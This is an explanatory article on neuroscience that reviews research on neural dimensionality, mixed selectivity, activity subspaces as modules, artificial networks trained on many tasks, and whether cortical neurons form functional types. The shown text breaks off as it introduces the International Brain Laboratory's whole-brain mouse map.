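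Nonlinear mixing can be understood in the same way. If the smell and the fruit in the mouse example varied continuously instead of each taking two values, the activity of the three neurons would form a curved sheet. The sheet would be intrinsically two-dimensional, because only two things vary, but it would occupy three dimensions, and a linear readout can use the extra one. Researchers may therefore get different answers from the same neurons depending on whether they count the variables behind the activity or what a readout can separate, and both answers may be right.

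The choice of experiment also affects the measured dimensionality. Rigotti and colleagues could not have found more than 24 dimensions, because their task had only 24 conditions. The number of distinct conditions is sometimes debatable. In an experiment discussed by Fusi and colleagues, monkeys reached towards 27 targets, but the maximum would be about nine if the neurons responded in nearly the same way to each group of three neighbouring targets. An activity pattern can also be too weak to explain much of the variation between trials but reliable enough for a readout to use. So "low-dimensional" may mean that a few patterns explain most of the activity, while "high-dimensional" may mean that a readout can separate most of the conditions.

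The brain may reduce dimensionality as well as increase it. In *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain* (2026), Lisa Feldman Barrett and Earl Miller describe the cortex as compressing signals. Sensory areas have many small neurons with relatively few connections. Towards the limbic areas, which help to regulate the body, neurons become fewer, larger and better connected. Barrett and Miller propose that signals lose detail along this route, so that many different sights and sounds are reduced to summaries such as "threat" or "reward". Signals travelling back expand these summaries into detailed predictions, which influence how the brain processes new input from the start.

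The anatomy fits this proposal, but a smaller number of neurons does not prove that their activity has fewer dimensions. Barrett and Miller's view is compatible with Rigotti's results. An image on the retina varies in many ways, most of which do not matter for a memory task. The brain could discard an object's exact lighting and position, keep its identity, and then combine that identity nonlinearly with the order of the objects and the kind of test. Fusi and colleagues had already proposed this sequence of reducing and then expanding the number of dimensions.

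Some of the disagreement, however, is about the brain itself, not only definitions. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) found that dimensionality can fall as an animal learns. Two macaques watched a blue or green circle followed by a square or a diamond. A reward came only after blue with a square or green with a diamond, so predicting it required combining colour and shape, the same kind of combination as the mouse's match. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, and they showed that they were learning by looking away more often when no reward was coming.

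The researchers recorded 376 neurons while the monkeys learned this rule, starting from the first session. Early on, a readout could decode the colour, the shape and whether the combination was rewarded, and the neurons seemed to mix these variables randomly. After weeks, the neurons carried less information about colour and shape but still carried information about the combination. Average decoding accuracy across all 35 ways of dividing the conditions also fell.

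The late neurons still mixed colour and shape nonlinearly, but increasingly they all tracked the same combination, so they added few dimensions. They would even count as pure if the variable were "reward is coming", so they might merely have signalled an expected reward. To test this, Wójcik and colleagues introduced two new colours that followed the same rule as the old ones, and looked at activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming. With learning, the neurons came to respond to each new colour as they did to the old colour with the same meaning, and again they lost information that the task did not require.

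These results support the idea that random mixing is useful while an animal is working out which variables matter. They are harder to reconcile with the suggestion that good performance depends on keeping dimensionality high. Wójcik and colleagues suspect that training explains much of the difference. Their monkeys saw the whole task on the first day and had one rule to learn, whereas other experimenters often teach a task in parts or alternate between tasks, as in the recognition and recall blocks. Animals trained that way may have more reason to keep currently irrelevant information. Nobody has yet tested this by teaching the same task both ways and comparing the neurons.

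## The view that modules are shared patterns of activity

Some neuroscientists think of a module as a pattern of activity across neurons rather than a group of neurons. In their view, two computations can be separate even when the same neurons contribute to both, as long as each has its own subspace of the population's activity. An area could therefore contain modules even if most of its neurons respond to several variables.

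### Silencing one signal in shared neurons

Suppose two neurons carry two independent signals, *a* and *b*. Neuron 1 fires at 10 + *a* + *b* spikes per second and neuron 2 at 10 + *a* − *b*. If *a* is 6 and *b* is 2, the rates are 18 and 14.

As in the example of the monkey judging fruit, destroying either neuron would impair both signals, so an experimenter who damaged one neuron at a time would find no double dissociation.

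But an experimenter who could adjust both neurons at once could silence either signal and leave the other intact. The average of the two rates is 10 + *a*, so the experimenter can work out *a* and subtract it from each neuron. This leaves rates of 12 and 8, which still differ by 4, or twice *b*. To silence *b* instead, the experimenter subtracts 2 from neuron 1 and adds 2 to neuron 2, which brings both to 16. This is a double dissociation between two directions in the activity space. Turning the axes of that space by 45 degrees would give one axis for each signal.

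Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, point out that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every unit in a network and still leave each computation in its own subspace.

A rotation cannot always separate two signals. If neuron 1 fires at 10 + *a* + *b* and neuron 2 at 10 + *b*, a change in *a* affects only neuron 1, while a change in *b* affects both equally. These two directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can line them both up with perpendicular axes. The experimenter can separate the signals with skewed axes instead. Subtracting neuron 2's rate from neuron 1's gives *a*, and subtracting 10 from neuron 2's rate gives *b*. This takes a general linear map, which can stretch and skew a space as well as rotate it.

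Separate subspaces lack some of the advantages of separate neurons. Saha and colleagues note that dedicated neurons save wiring, because a circuit that needs one function has to connect only to the neurons for that function. If those neurons also lie together, damage elsewhere will spare the function. In the example, a stroke would impair both signals because they share the same neurons. Double dissociations in patients are therefore evidence of more than separate subspaces.

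### Tasks assembled from shared parts

Shared subspaces could allow the brain to build new tasks from old parts. To look for evidence of this, Timothy Buschman's laboratory at Princeton trained two monkeys on three tasks (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025, *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*). The monkeys saw pictures that each had a colour between red and green and a shape between two invented forms, a "bunny" and a "tee". They answered by looking towards a corner of the screen.

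| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Bunny or tee | Upper left or lower right |
| Colour A | Green or red | Upper left or lower right |
| Colour B | Green or red | Lower left or upper right |

The colour A task uses the same judgement as colour B and the same eye movements as the shape task. The task changed whenever a monkey was doing well enough, and the monkey had to work out the new task from its rewards.

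The researchers recorded from neurons in five regions, including 480 in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Neurons in all five mixed several variables. To see whether tasks shared subspaces, they trained a classifier on one task and tested it on another, much as Bernardi and colleagues had done to test generalisation.

A classifier trained on prefrontal activity to distinguish red from green during the colour B task also worked during the colour A task. It could not have been relying on eye movements, because the same colour required different movements in the two tasks. A classifier trained to distinguish eye movements during the shape task also worked during colour A, although the monkeys were judging colour. So colour A seems to share one subspace with colour B and another with the shape task.

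The two subspaces also became active in sequence. During colour A, colour information appeared about 60 milliseconds before movement information, and the strength of the colour signal on a given trial predicted the later movement signal. In colour B, the same colour signal predicted movements along the other diagonal.

Colour A never directly followed the shape task, because each change of task also changed the diagonal along which the monkeys had to look. After the shape task and then a period of colour B, the monkeys took dozens of trials to discover that the next task was colour A rather than shape. Over those trials, the accuracy of decoding colour from the shared subspace rose from 64 to 69 per cent, while accuracy for shape fell from 53 to 49 per cent, where guessing would give 50. These changes are small, but they fit Tafazoli and colleagues' conclusion that the brain strengthens the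 subspaces a task needs and weakens the others.

The colour classifiers transferred less well between tasks in other regions, including the parietal cortex, the inferior temporal cortex and the frontal eye fields. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, they did not transfer significantly, even though colour could be decoded within each task. Only the movement subspace was shared in all five regions. The regions may differ because sharing helps an animal apply what it learns in one task to another, but also makes the tasks more likely to interfere with each other. *Compositional architecture* notes that earlier studies suggested the components of working memory were specific to each task.

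The monkey experiment shows that a classifier can use the same subspace in two tasks. Nobody silenced the colour subspace to test whether performance on both colour tasks would drop, so the monkeys' decisions may have depended on other activity.

### A memory for tones and plans

Buschman also worked with Yuma Osako and Mriganka Sur to study whether one subspace can do the same job for different kinds of information. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (Osako, Buschman and Sur, 2025) describes their experiment with mice. *Nature Neuroscience* published the paper in August 2026.

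The mice heard two tones, each high or low, with a one-second delay between them. After another one-second delay, they had to lick a spout if the tones matched and keep still if they differed. A mouse had to remember the first tone during the first delay because it could not yet tell whether to lick, since either tone could begin a matching pair. During the second delay, it needed to remember only whether to lick.

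The researchers recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex. In the prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to distinguish high from low tones during the first delay also predicted whether the mouse would lick when applied to activity from the second delay. The pattern for a low tone resembled the one for licking, and the pattern for a high tone resembled the one for keeping still. Mice whose two memory subspaces overlapped more tended to perform better. While a tone was playing, the neurons represented it in a different subspace, which was the same for the first and second tones.

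Osako and colleagues conclude that the prefrontal cortex has a subspace for holding information of any kind in memory. The subspace would be a module defined by the operation it performs, much as Anderson suggested that a region might do one kind of processing for many tasks.

The contrast with the parietal cortex is less clear. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks*, parietal neurons appeared to store only the tone. But in the 2025 preprint, two of the three groups of parietal neurons also carried information about licking during the second delay. It is safer to conclude that the two kinds of memory shared a subspace more strongly in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex.

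The mice's training suggests another explanation for the shared subspace. At first, the first tone was always low and the second was either low or high, so a low second tone always meant that the mice should lick. Osako and colleagues suspect that this is why the patterns for low tones and licking became aligned. If so, the shared direction might partly reflect a learned link between low tones and reward, not a general-purpose memory. Recording the same neurons while mice remembered something unrelated to licking would help test this explanation.

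The mouse results also differ from the example in which both neurons contribute equally to both signals. When Osako and colleagues sorted the prefrontal neurons by their responses, they found four groups. One contributed most to the memory subspace and another to the tone subspace. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the brain reuses modules than that modules can exist without specialised neurons.

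Using light to silence neurons across either whole area made the mice less accurate in almost every part of the trial. This shows that the task needs both areas, but not what each group of neurons does. The researchers silenced the groups separately only in artificial networks trained to reproduce the recordings. There, silencing the tone group impaired performance while a tone was playing, and silencing the memory group impaired it late in the delays. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences says the researchers plan to inhibit the modules in animals.

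Giving a subspace a permanent label, such as "the colour subspace", may also be misleading, because the label may describe only how the brain is using that subspace at the time. In *Recycling of prefrontal subspaces dynamically multiplexes information*, Wentz, Brincat and colleagues used two sets of recordings to challenge the assumption that a prefrontal subspace carries specific information within a specific period.

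### Networks trained on many tasks

Researchers can change the activity of every unit in an artificial network at every moment, which allows experiments that are not yet practical in animals. Much of this work builds on Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019), who trained single networks to perform 20 tasks, many of them taken from experiments on monkeys. The networks were recurrent, meaning that their units feed back to one another, so activity can outlast the input that caused it.

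In many of these networks, the units formed clusters, each involved in tasks that had something in common. Disabling a cluster impaired those tasks and spared others. But clustering depended on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. Clusters were common with softplus, which gives only positive outputs, and rare with tanh, which gives outputs between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues suggested studying tanh networks through the activity of the whole population of units.

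In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied networks trained on 15 tasks. They looked for recurring ways in which a network's activity changed over time, which they called dynamical motifs. In one motif, the activity settled on a ring of stable states, and its position on the ring stored the direction the network had to remember. A network trained to respond either towards a remembered stimulus or away from it used the same ring for both tasks.

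Driscoll and colleagues tested whether tasks share motifs simply to save space in a small network. They trained networks almost ten times larger and removed the noise, but the tasks still shared motifs. In other networks, only similar tasks share patterns of activity. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, but the fifth, which needed more working memory, used one nearly perpendicular to the rest.

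Driscoll and colleagues also suggested why softplus networks form clusters. Motifs that might interfere with each other need perpendicular subspaces. Two patterns of activity are perpendicular if multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the products gives zero. If no output is negative, no product is negative, so the sum can be zero only if every product is zero. The two patterns must therefore use separate units. If outputs can be negative, patterns that share units can still be perpendicular, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. This may not be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues had found few clusters even with a version of tanh that cuts off negative outputs.

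Driscoll and colleagues compared the activity of networks during different parts of the tasks and concluded that tanh networks have similar clusters that are "not aligned to unit axes". The two kinds of network may also differ in other ways, since *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* found that the activity of tanh networks followed different paths from that of networks with two other activation functions on the same tasks. Similar activity also does not show that the computations in a tanh network can be silenced separately.

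### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues tested this by defining three levels of modularity. Two functions are modular at the unit level if they depend on separate sets of units. They are modular at the orthogonal level if a rotation can put them in separate subspaces, and at the linear level if a general linear map can, provided it does not stretch some directions vastly more than others. Each level includes the one before it, since sorting units into groups is a special case of rotation and rotation is a special case of a linear map.

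The researchers trained networks of 256 units on 11 of Yang's tasks and focused on two that have little in common. One required the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other required it to report which of two stimuli was stronger. At each level, a program searched for a way to divide the network's activity into three parts: one with enough information for the first task, one with enough for the second, and a remainder.

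The researchers then ran an ablation test on 500 new trials of each task, removing one part and measuring the damage. At every time step, they transformed the activity, set that part to zero, transformed the result back and let the network continue.

The score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative results counted as zero. Suppose removing part A lowers accuracy on task A by 0.6 and on task B by 0.1, while removing part B lowers accuracy on task B by 0.5 and on task A by 0.05. The score is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A high score therefore requires a double dissociation.

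| How the activity was divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing the units that seemed most specialised for one task damaged the other so much that the score was zero. Searching for a better way to sort the units raised the score only to 0.08. Rotation and the linear map scored much higher, which is good evidence that the network kept the two tasks partly separate without using separate units for each.

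The search is imperfect. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation, but in the softplus network the search found a linear map scoring only 0.70 and a rotation scoring 0.73. A low score could therefore mean that the search missed a division that exists.

Rotating the activity does not always reveal modules. Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Sorting units and rotating the activity both gave scores near zero, but a linear map with 15 dimensions for each judgement scored about 0.28. Removing the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion by about 39 per cent and on colour by less than 4 per cent.

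In the same networks, the researchers found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion and the one that best predicted colour. Each accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in its variable, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks evidently had the same information in other directions. An experimenter who had only decoded the variables, as in the monkey and mouse recordings, without removing the first two directions, might have concluded that the network depended on those directions.

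### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues also applied the three levels to networks that other researchers had trained on pictures and text. For pictures, they tried to separate content, such as the objects and layout of a scene, from artistic style. They redrew each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, then trained a map to put versions of the same scene close together in one subspace and pictures in the same style close together in another.

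For the test, they used new scenes and styles and looked up each picture's nearest neighbours in each subspace. In an image model called Swin-Base, sorting units barely separated the two properties, with only 1.1 times as many style matches in the style subspace as in the content subspace. The ratio was about 7 with rotation and about 16 with a general linear map. For content matches, the corresponding ratios were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other image models showed the same order, although one family, the ResNets, separated style poorly at every level.

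The researchers tried to separate grammar from meaning in sentences. When they sorted units in one model, the meaning subspace identified a sentence with the same grammar about two thirds as often as the grammar subspace did. When they used a linear map, the meaning subspace did so only about a sixteenth as often. Sentences with the same meaning were easier to match because they often shared words, while sentences with the same grammar shared very few.

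The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments measured only which pictures or sentences were close together. The results show that the models' activity contains separable information, but not that a model would still recognise textures after losing its content subspace, which Saha and colleagues suggest testing next.

The separated parts also predicted human fMRI signals to different degrees. Style was the better predictor in V1 and V2, and content was better in higher visual areas. In the language network, meaning was a better predictor than grammar, but the model's complete activity was better than either. Previous scans had shown no reliable division between voxels for grammar and voxels for meaning in that network, and separate subspaces could explain why. The predictions do not establish this, because a subspace of a model can match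 brain activity even if the brain has no such subspace.

### Can a flexible map find modules anywhere?

A general linear map for 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers. That may be enough for a program to produce two "modules" from any network, in which case we would learn nothing about how the network works from finding them. Saha and colleagues raise this objection themselves.

Part of their answer is to test each map on new trials, where a division that only fitted accidents of the training data should fail. They also repeated the search after shuffling the correct answers, which should make it fail. In the ten networks that judged motion or colour, the correct map scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.010 for the maps found after shuffling. They also tried 100 random maps for each network, which stretched the space as much as the correct map but in random directions, and these scored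 0.0009. No random or shuffled map scored as high as the correct one for its network.

The method also correctly failed to separate tasks that overlap. Saha and colleagues paired the task of choosing the stronger stimulus with a version that added a delay, and with another in which the network had to ignore some of the stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, no score was above 0.06. In the image model, shuffled labels produced almost no separation. The method also could not separate the exact content of a digit's picture from the digit's identity, which is unsurprising because the content determines the identity.

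These controls show that a flexible map cannot create a double dissociation from nothing. But two unrelated functions can easily meet the test for linear modularity. If one weighted sum of the units' activity gives signal *a* and a different one gives signal *b*, a linear map can use the two sums as axes. Most of the failures came from scrambled labels or from functions that overlap by definition, so they do not show how often two unrelated functions would be inseparable in a network.

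The ablation test is more demanding because the network has to keep working after losing part of its activity, and copies of the information elsewhere could make up for the loss. The results from the recurrent networks are therefore stronger than those from pictures and sentences. Some of the maps for pictures also stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others, so they may have been amplifying signals too faint for the rest of the network to use.

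In a brain, the equivalent test would require raising some neurons' firing rates and lowering others' by the right amounts from moment to moment. Osako and colleagues mention holographic stimulation, which uses patterned light to control chosen neurons, as a possible way to test their modules.

### When modules line up with neurons

A pair of mixed neurons can carry the same information as a pair of pure ones, so it is not obvious why a network should adopt one arrangement over the other. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, propose that the choice depends on energy. Firing rates cannot be negative, so a neuron that signals both high and low values needs a baseline high enough that its rate doesn't reach zero before the value reaches its minimum, and a higher baseline uses more energy.

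Suppose two neurons have to represent an animal's position in a square room, where its east–west position, *x*, and north–south position, *y*, both run from −1 to 1. Two pure neurons can fire at 1 + *x* and 1 + *y*. Two mixed neurons can instead fire at (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2, each plus the lowest baseline that prevents negative rates. Dividing by √2 keeps the signals the same size overall. Energy in the table is the average of the squared firing rates, added over the two neurons.

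| Places the animal visits | Pure neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The four corners | 4 | 6 |
| The midpoints of the four walls | 3 | 2 |

In the corners, *x* and *y* can both be at their lowest, so the first mixed neuron needs a baseline of about 1.4. At the midpoints of the walls, one is always zero when the other is at an extreme, so a baseline of about 0.7 is enough. Mixing therefore wastes energy in the corners but saves it at the midpoints.

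Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact version of this for simple linear networks that must reproduce their inputs using as little energy as possible. They plot every combination of the variables as a point and draw the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The best code uses only pure neurons if this shape encloses an ellipse calculated from the data. Otherwise, at least some neurons are mixed. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square formed by the room's corners encloses it, but the diamond formed by the midpoints does not.

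Whether two variables have separate neurons depends on whether their extreme values occur together, not on whether the variables are statistically independent. Two correlated variables can still have separate neurons if every combination of their extreme values sometimes occurs. In one test, removing a single data point changed the best code from pure to mixed.

The proof covers only simple networks, but Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendency in more realistic ones. They trained a nonlinear network to identify which region of an image contained a bright dot and the dot's position within that region. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers made the units much more mixed. Removing other combinations, or making the answers correlated while keeping the extremes, had less effect.

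In the room example, *x* and *y* have separate subspaces whichever pair of neurons represents them. The theory therefore explains when modules align with single neurons, but not whether separate subspaces exist. It also gives a reason for mixed selectivity unrelated to the flexibility that Rigotti and colleagues emphasised.

Limited resources can encourage specialisation too. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two groups of units, with many connections inside each group and fewer between the groups. Each group received a different handwritten digit. The correct answer also depended on whether the digits were both odd, both even or one of each, so the groups had to exchange a little information.

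Each group in such a network specialised only weakly in recognising its own digit, even when only about a tenth of the possible connections between the groups existed. Three measures gave the same result: how well another network could identify each digit from one group's activity, how much accuracy fell after the researchers removed a group, and how strongly a group's activity depended on each digit. Specialisation rose sharply only when there were very few connections. A wiring diagram with clear clusters is therefore poor evidence that the clusters have separate jobs.

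Béna and Goodman also varied the inputs and the size of the groups. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits tended to be the same, because knowing one then helped to identify the other. When both groups saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each group was too small to recognise both digits alone. These results are compatible with the finding that large networks share motifs between tasks. Driscoll and colleagues asked whether several tasks use the same component, whereas Béna and Goodman asked whether different components occupy different groups of units.

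Whether modules appear may also depend on the task. Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, found that modules can develop when the right response to an input depends on the context. The mice studied by Osako and colleagues had to respond to the same first tone in different ways depending on the second. Osako and colleagues think this demand may explain why they found distinct groups of neurons when many other researchers, using simpler tasks, had not.

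## Whether cortical neurons fall into functional types

Osako and colleagues found four groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice, but many neuroscientists doubt that neurons in such areas fall into distinct groups. If they do, researchers can name the types, count them and study how they connect. If they do not, a label such as "value neuron" covers only part of a continuum, and another researcher could reasonably have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

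People disagree strongly about whether neurons are specialised or have mixed selectivity, and the two sides expect different results from the same recordings. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that a packed 2023 conference session on the subject was so vehement that it surprised even Lorenzo Posani, one of its organisers.

### Mixed neurons can still form groups

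Neurons that respond to several variables can still fall into functional types. Suppose each neuron is described by two numbers: how many more spikes per second it fires when an object is red instead of green, and how many more when the object is a circle instead of a square.

| Population | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2 | 6, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 5 |
| B | 4, 2 | 1, 7 | 6, −3 | −5, 5 |

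All eight neurons have mixed selectivity. In population A, colour always has twice the effect of shape, so the neurons belong to one type and differ only in how strongly they respond. In population B, the ratio varies from neuron to neuron, and there is no natural way to group them. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, call the pattern in A "categorical" and the pattern in B "category-free".

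A categorical population can also contain several mixed types. Colour might affect one group of neurons twice as much as shape does, and another group only a third as much. A population of pure neurons is the special case in which each type responds to only one variable.

Counting mixed neurons therefore cannot show whether a population has types. Researchers have to compare the neurons' response profiles, which are lists of numbers like the pairs in the table, with one number for each variable or condition.

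### How to test for groups

David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland (2014) designed a test that compares the directions of response profiles. A profile of "4, 2", for example, can be drawn as an arrow that goes four steps along a colour axis and two along a shape axis. The arrows in population A all point the same way, while those in population B point in four directions. The test measures the angles between each neuron's arrow and its nearest neighbours, then compares them with those that random arrows would produce.

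Suppose four neurons have arrows at 20, 25, 30 and 35 degrees, and another four at 110, 115, 120 and 125 degrees. Every arrow is 5 degrees from its nearest neighbour. If the eight arrows pointed in random directions, the median angle to the nearest neighbour would be about 17 degrees. The test expresses the difference as a fraction of the random value, here (17 − 5)/17, or about 0.7. A value near zero would mean no more grouping than chance. The real test works in more dimensions and uses several neighbours for each neuron, but the reasoning is the same.

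The result depends on which random data the neurons are compared with. If neurons that prefer red also tend to prefer circles, and the profiles form a long, thin cloud with no gaps, many arrows will point along the cloud's length and have close neighbours. The population will then look grouped compared with arrows that point equally in all directions. A fairer comparison uses random data with the same elongation.

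Another approach uses a computer program to divide the neurons into clusters and then measures how good the clusters are, usually with the silhouette score. For each neuron, *a* is the average distance to the other neurons in its cluster and *b* is the average distance to the neurons in the nearest other cluster. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 8, the score is 0.75. A negative score suggests that the program put the neuron in the wrong cluster.

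A clustering program returns clusters whether or not any exist, and those clusters can score high even when the data contain no groups. If neurons lay evenly along a line and the program cut the line in half, the average score would be about 0.63. Researchers therefore also run the program on many random datasets, each drawn from a single cloud with the same average, elongation and number of neurons as the real data. Only a score well above those from the random data is evidence of groups.

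A population that does have types can also fail the test. Suppose two equally common types differ by 4 spikes per second in their average response to red. If noise makes the estimates for individual neurons scatter with a standard deviation of 2 or more, the distribution of estimates has only one peak.

### Rats and monkeys with and without types

Experiments on rats and monkeys have given conflicting answers. Raposo and colleagues found no functional groups of neurons in the parietal cortex of rats, but Junya Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) found groups in the rat orbitofrontal cortex. In monkeys, Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019, *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*) also found groups in the orbitofrontal cortex, whereas Tommy Blanchard, Steven Piantadosi and Benjamin Hayden (2018) had found none there. Diaz-deLeon and colleagues (2022; reviewed in Bayones,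 2026, *The geometry of cognition*) found none in the monkey dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements.

| Researchers | Animal and area | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raposo and colleagues | Rat, posterior parietal cortex | Judge whether clicks or flashes come fast or slowly | None |
| Hirokawa and colleagues | Rat, orbitofrontal cortex | Judge odours for varying rewards | Nine |
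| Onken and colleagues | Monkey, orbitofrontal cortex | Choose between amounts of two juices | At least two |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Monkey, orbitofrontal cortex | Choose between two gambles | None |
| Diaz-deLeon and colleagues | Monkey, dorsal premotor cortex | Classify vibrations on the skin | None |

The rats in Raposo's experiment heard clicks, saw flashes or got both, and went to one side or the other to report their decision. Parietal neurons combined the choice with the type of evidence in widely varying proportions, and the angle test showed no more grouping than expected by chance. The neurons did not fall into groups by the timing of their responses either. Raposo and colleagues concluded that the parietal cortex contains a single network, which other areas read in different ways as the animal's needs change.

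Hirokawa and colleagues described each orbitofrontal neuron by its responses in 42 conditions. A clustering program divided the neurons into nine groups, and the average profile of each group matched one quantity in a model of how the rats made their choices, such as their confidence. The researchers also identified neurons that send signals to the striatum, and found that these mostly carried a single quantity, a combined estimate of the value of the choice. This second finding is some of the best evidence for functional types in the frontal cortex, because the researchers picked out the neurons by where they send signals, not by how they respond.

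Onken and colleagues analysed 1,008 neurons from two monkeys. They treated a neuron's activity in each of several periods within a trial, such as the half-second after the offers appeared, as a separate response. This gave 2,047 responses that varied with the offers or the choice. The same laboratory had previously found that most such responses followed one of four variables: the value of juice A on offer, the value of juice B on offer, the value of the chosen juice, or which juice the monkey chose.

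The laboratory's earlier argument for types was that few responses fell midway between two variables. Onken and colleagues used simulated data to show that this argument can fail. They created one compact cluster and one long, curved band with no gaps. If an analyst picks a variable at each end of the band and another in the cluster, some responses in the middle of the band lie closest to the cluster's variable, so the analyst assigns them to it. The band then appears to have a gap between its two ends.

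Their new method therefore starts by clustering the responses without reference to any variable. It then searches a list of ten variables for the set that would group the responses most similarly. The best match had four clusters and two variables. Each variable accounts for two clusters because the researchers added a mirror image of every response, so that raising and lowering the firing rate would count as the same kind of selectivity. When they asked for eight clusters, the method selected the four variables from the earlier work. Onken and colleagues think the method tends to underestimate the number of variables when these are correlated, as they were in the juice task. The number of types is therefore much less certain than the finding that the responses are not spread evenly.

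They also applied Raposo's angle test and got a score of 0.67. Random data would score that high less than one time in a thousand. So the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex and the rats' parietal cortex differ even on the same test, although Raposo and colleagues had far fewer neurons.

The main controls in the juice study don't rule out that the neurons form one long cloud without gaps rather than separate groups. Onken and colleagues compared the real responses with points spread evenly in all directions, and with data in which they had shuffled responses between neurons separately for each kind of trial. Both comparisons remove the ordinary correlations between kinds of trial. A neuron that fires strongly for three drops of apple juice will usually fire fairly strongly for two, which by itself pushes the profiles towards certain directions and might make a continuous cloud look categorical.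 Hirokawa and colleagues compared their rats' neurons with random data of the same elongation, so their case for separate groups is stronger.

Blanchard and colleagues had monkeys choose between a gamble whose outcome they would learn soon and one whose outcome they would learn only at the end of the trial. The researchers measured how each neuron responded to the size of the stakes and to whether the outcome would be revealed early. The neurons did not form separate groups for the two variables, which suggested that the population has no distinct functional categories.

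Onken and colleagues reply that the neurons may have followed variables other than stakes and informativeness. For example, one group might fire in proportion to the value of the informative gamble and another in proportion to the value of the uninformative one. Both groups would depend on stakes and informativeness together, so an analyst who uses those two variables as axes would find neurons between the axes and might miss the groups. This is a fair criticism of the method, but Onken and colleagues did not show that Blanchard's neurons divide in this way. Hayden still thinks that categories mislead researchers, and told The Transmitter that a diverse population handles risky choices, rather than a dedicated cluster of value neurons.

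Researchers who prefer the category-free view also suspect that some of the types are artefacts of old recording methods. Liam Paninski, a statistician at Columbia University, points out that an experimenter with a single electrode can easily miss quiet neurons that respond to many things. Missing these neurons may have made specialists seem more common than they are, but this is not a full explanation, because Raposo and Blanchard both found category-free populations before probes with hundreds of recording sites were widely used.

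In the premotor experiment Bayones describes, the category of a vibration and the timing of the trial occupied separate subspaces, while single neurons formed a continuous spread with no clear clusters. A module made of a pattern of activity, as in the work of Saha and colleagues, therefore does not need its own type of neuron.

### More mixing in the prefrontal cortex

Dang and colleagues compared nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Two macaques saw a white square on a screen, waited three seconds and saw a second square. The monkeys had to keep their eyes still if the squares were in the same place and look at the second one if they were not. The researchers tested whether each neuron's preference for particular locations depended on whether the square came first or second.

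Nonlinear mixing appeared in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7 per cent) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4 per cent). Prefrontal neurons were also more selective overall, which could have produced the difference, so the researchers compared samples with the same proportions of selective neurons. Nonlinear mixing was still more common in the prefrontal cortex, at 8.6 per cent compared with 6.6 per cent in one comparison and 6.2 per cent compared with 4.5 per cent in another.

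The test has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, so about 33 of the 654 parietal neurons should have passed it even if none mixed the variables nonlinearly. The parietal result is therefore no better than chance. In the prefrontal cortex, 35 neurons passed, clearly more than the 20 or so expected by chance but still a small minority. Dang and colleagues call the nonlinear selectivity in the two areas "only limited".

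They also found no appreciable difference in nonlinear mixing between correct and error trials, whereas Rigotti and colleagues had found that dimensionality dropped sharply when monkeys made errors. However, Rigotti and colleagues measured what a readout could extract from the whole population, where many nonlinear effects too weak to detect in single neurons can add up. Dang's analysis also left out the trials in which the squares were in different places, because the second square was always in the same spot on those trials. It therefore could not show how neurons combined the two locations, which is the combination the task required.

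Nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex increased during each day's session, as the monkeys got better at the task. This suggests that the amount of mixing can change within hours. But the experiment does not show whether the neurons form types, because the 35 prefrontal neurons might all have mixed the variables in the same way or each in a different way.

### One task across the whole mouse brain

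Experiments like these are hard to compare because they differ in species, brain area, task and statistical method. The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups, removed most of these differences by having 12 laboratories train mice on the same task. Its brain map, published in *Nature* in 2025, covers 621,733 neurons from 279 brain areas in 139 mice. Only about 76,000 of these neurons passed strict tests that the signal came from a single cell.

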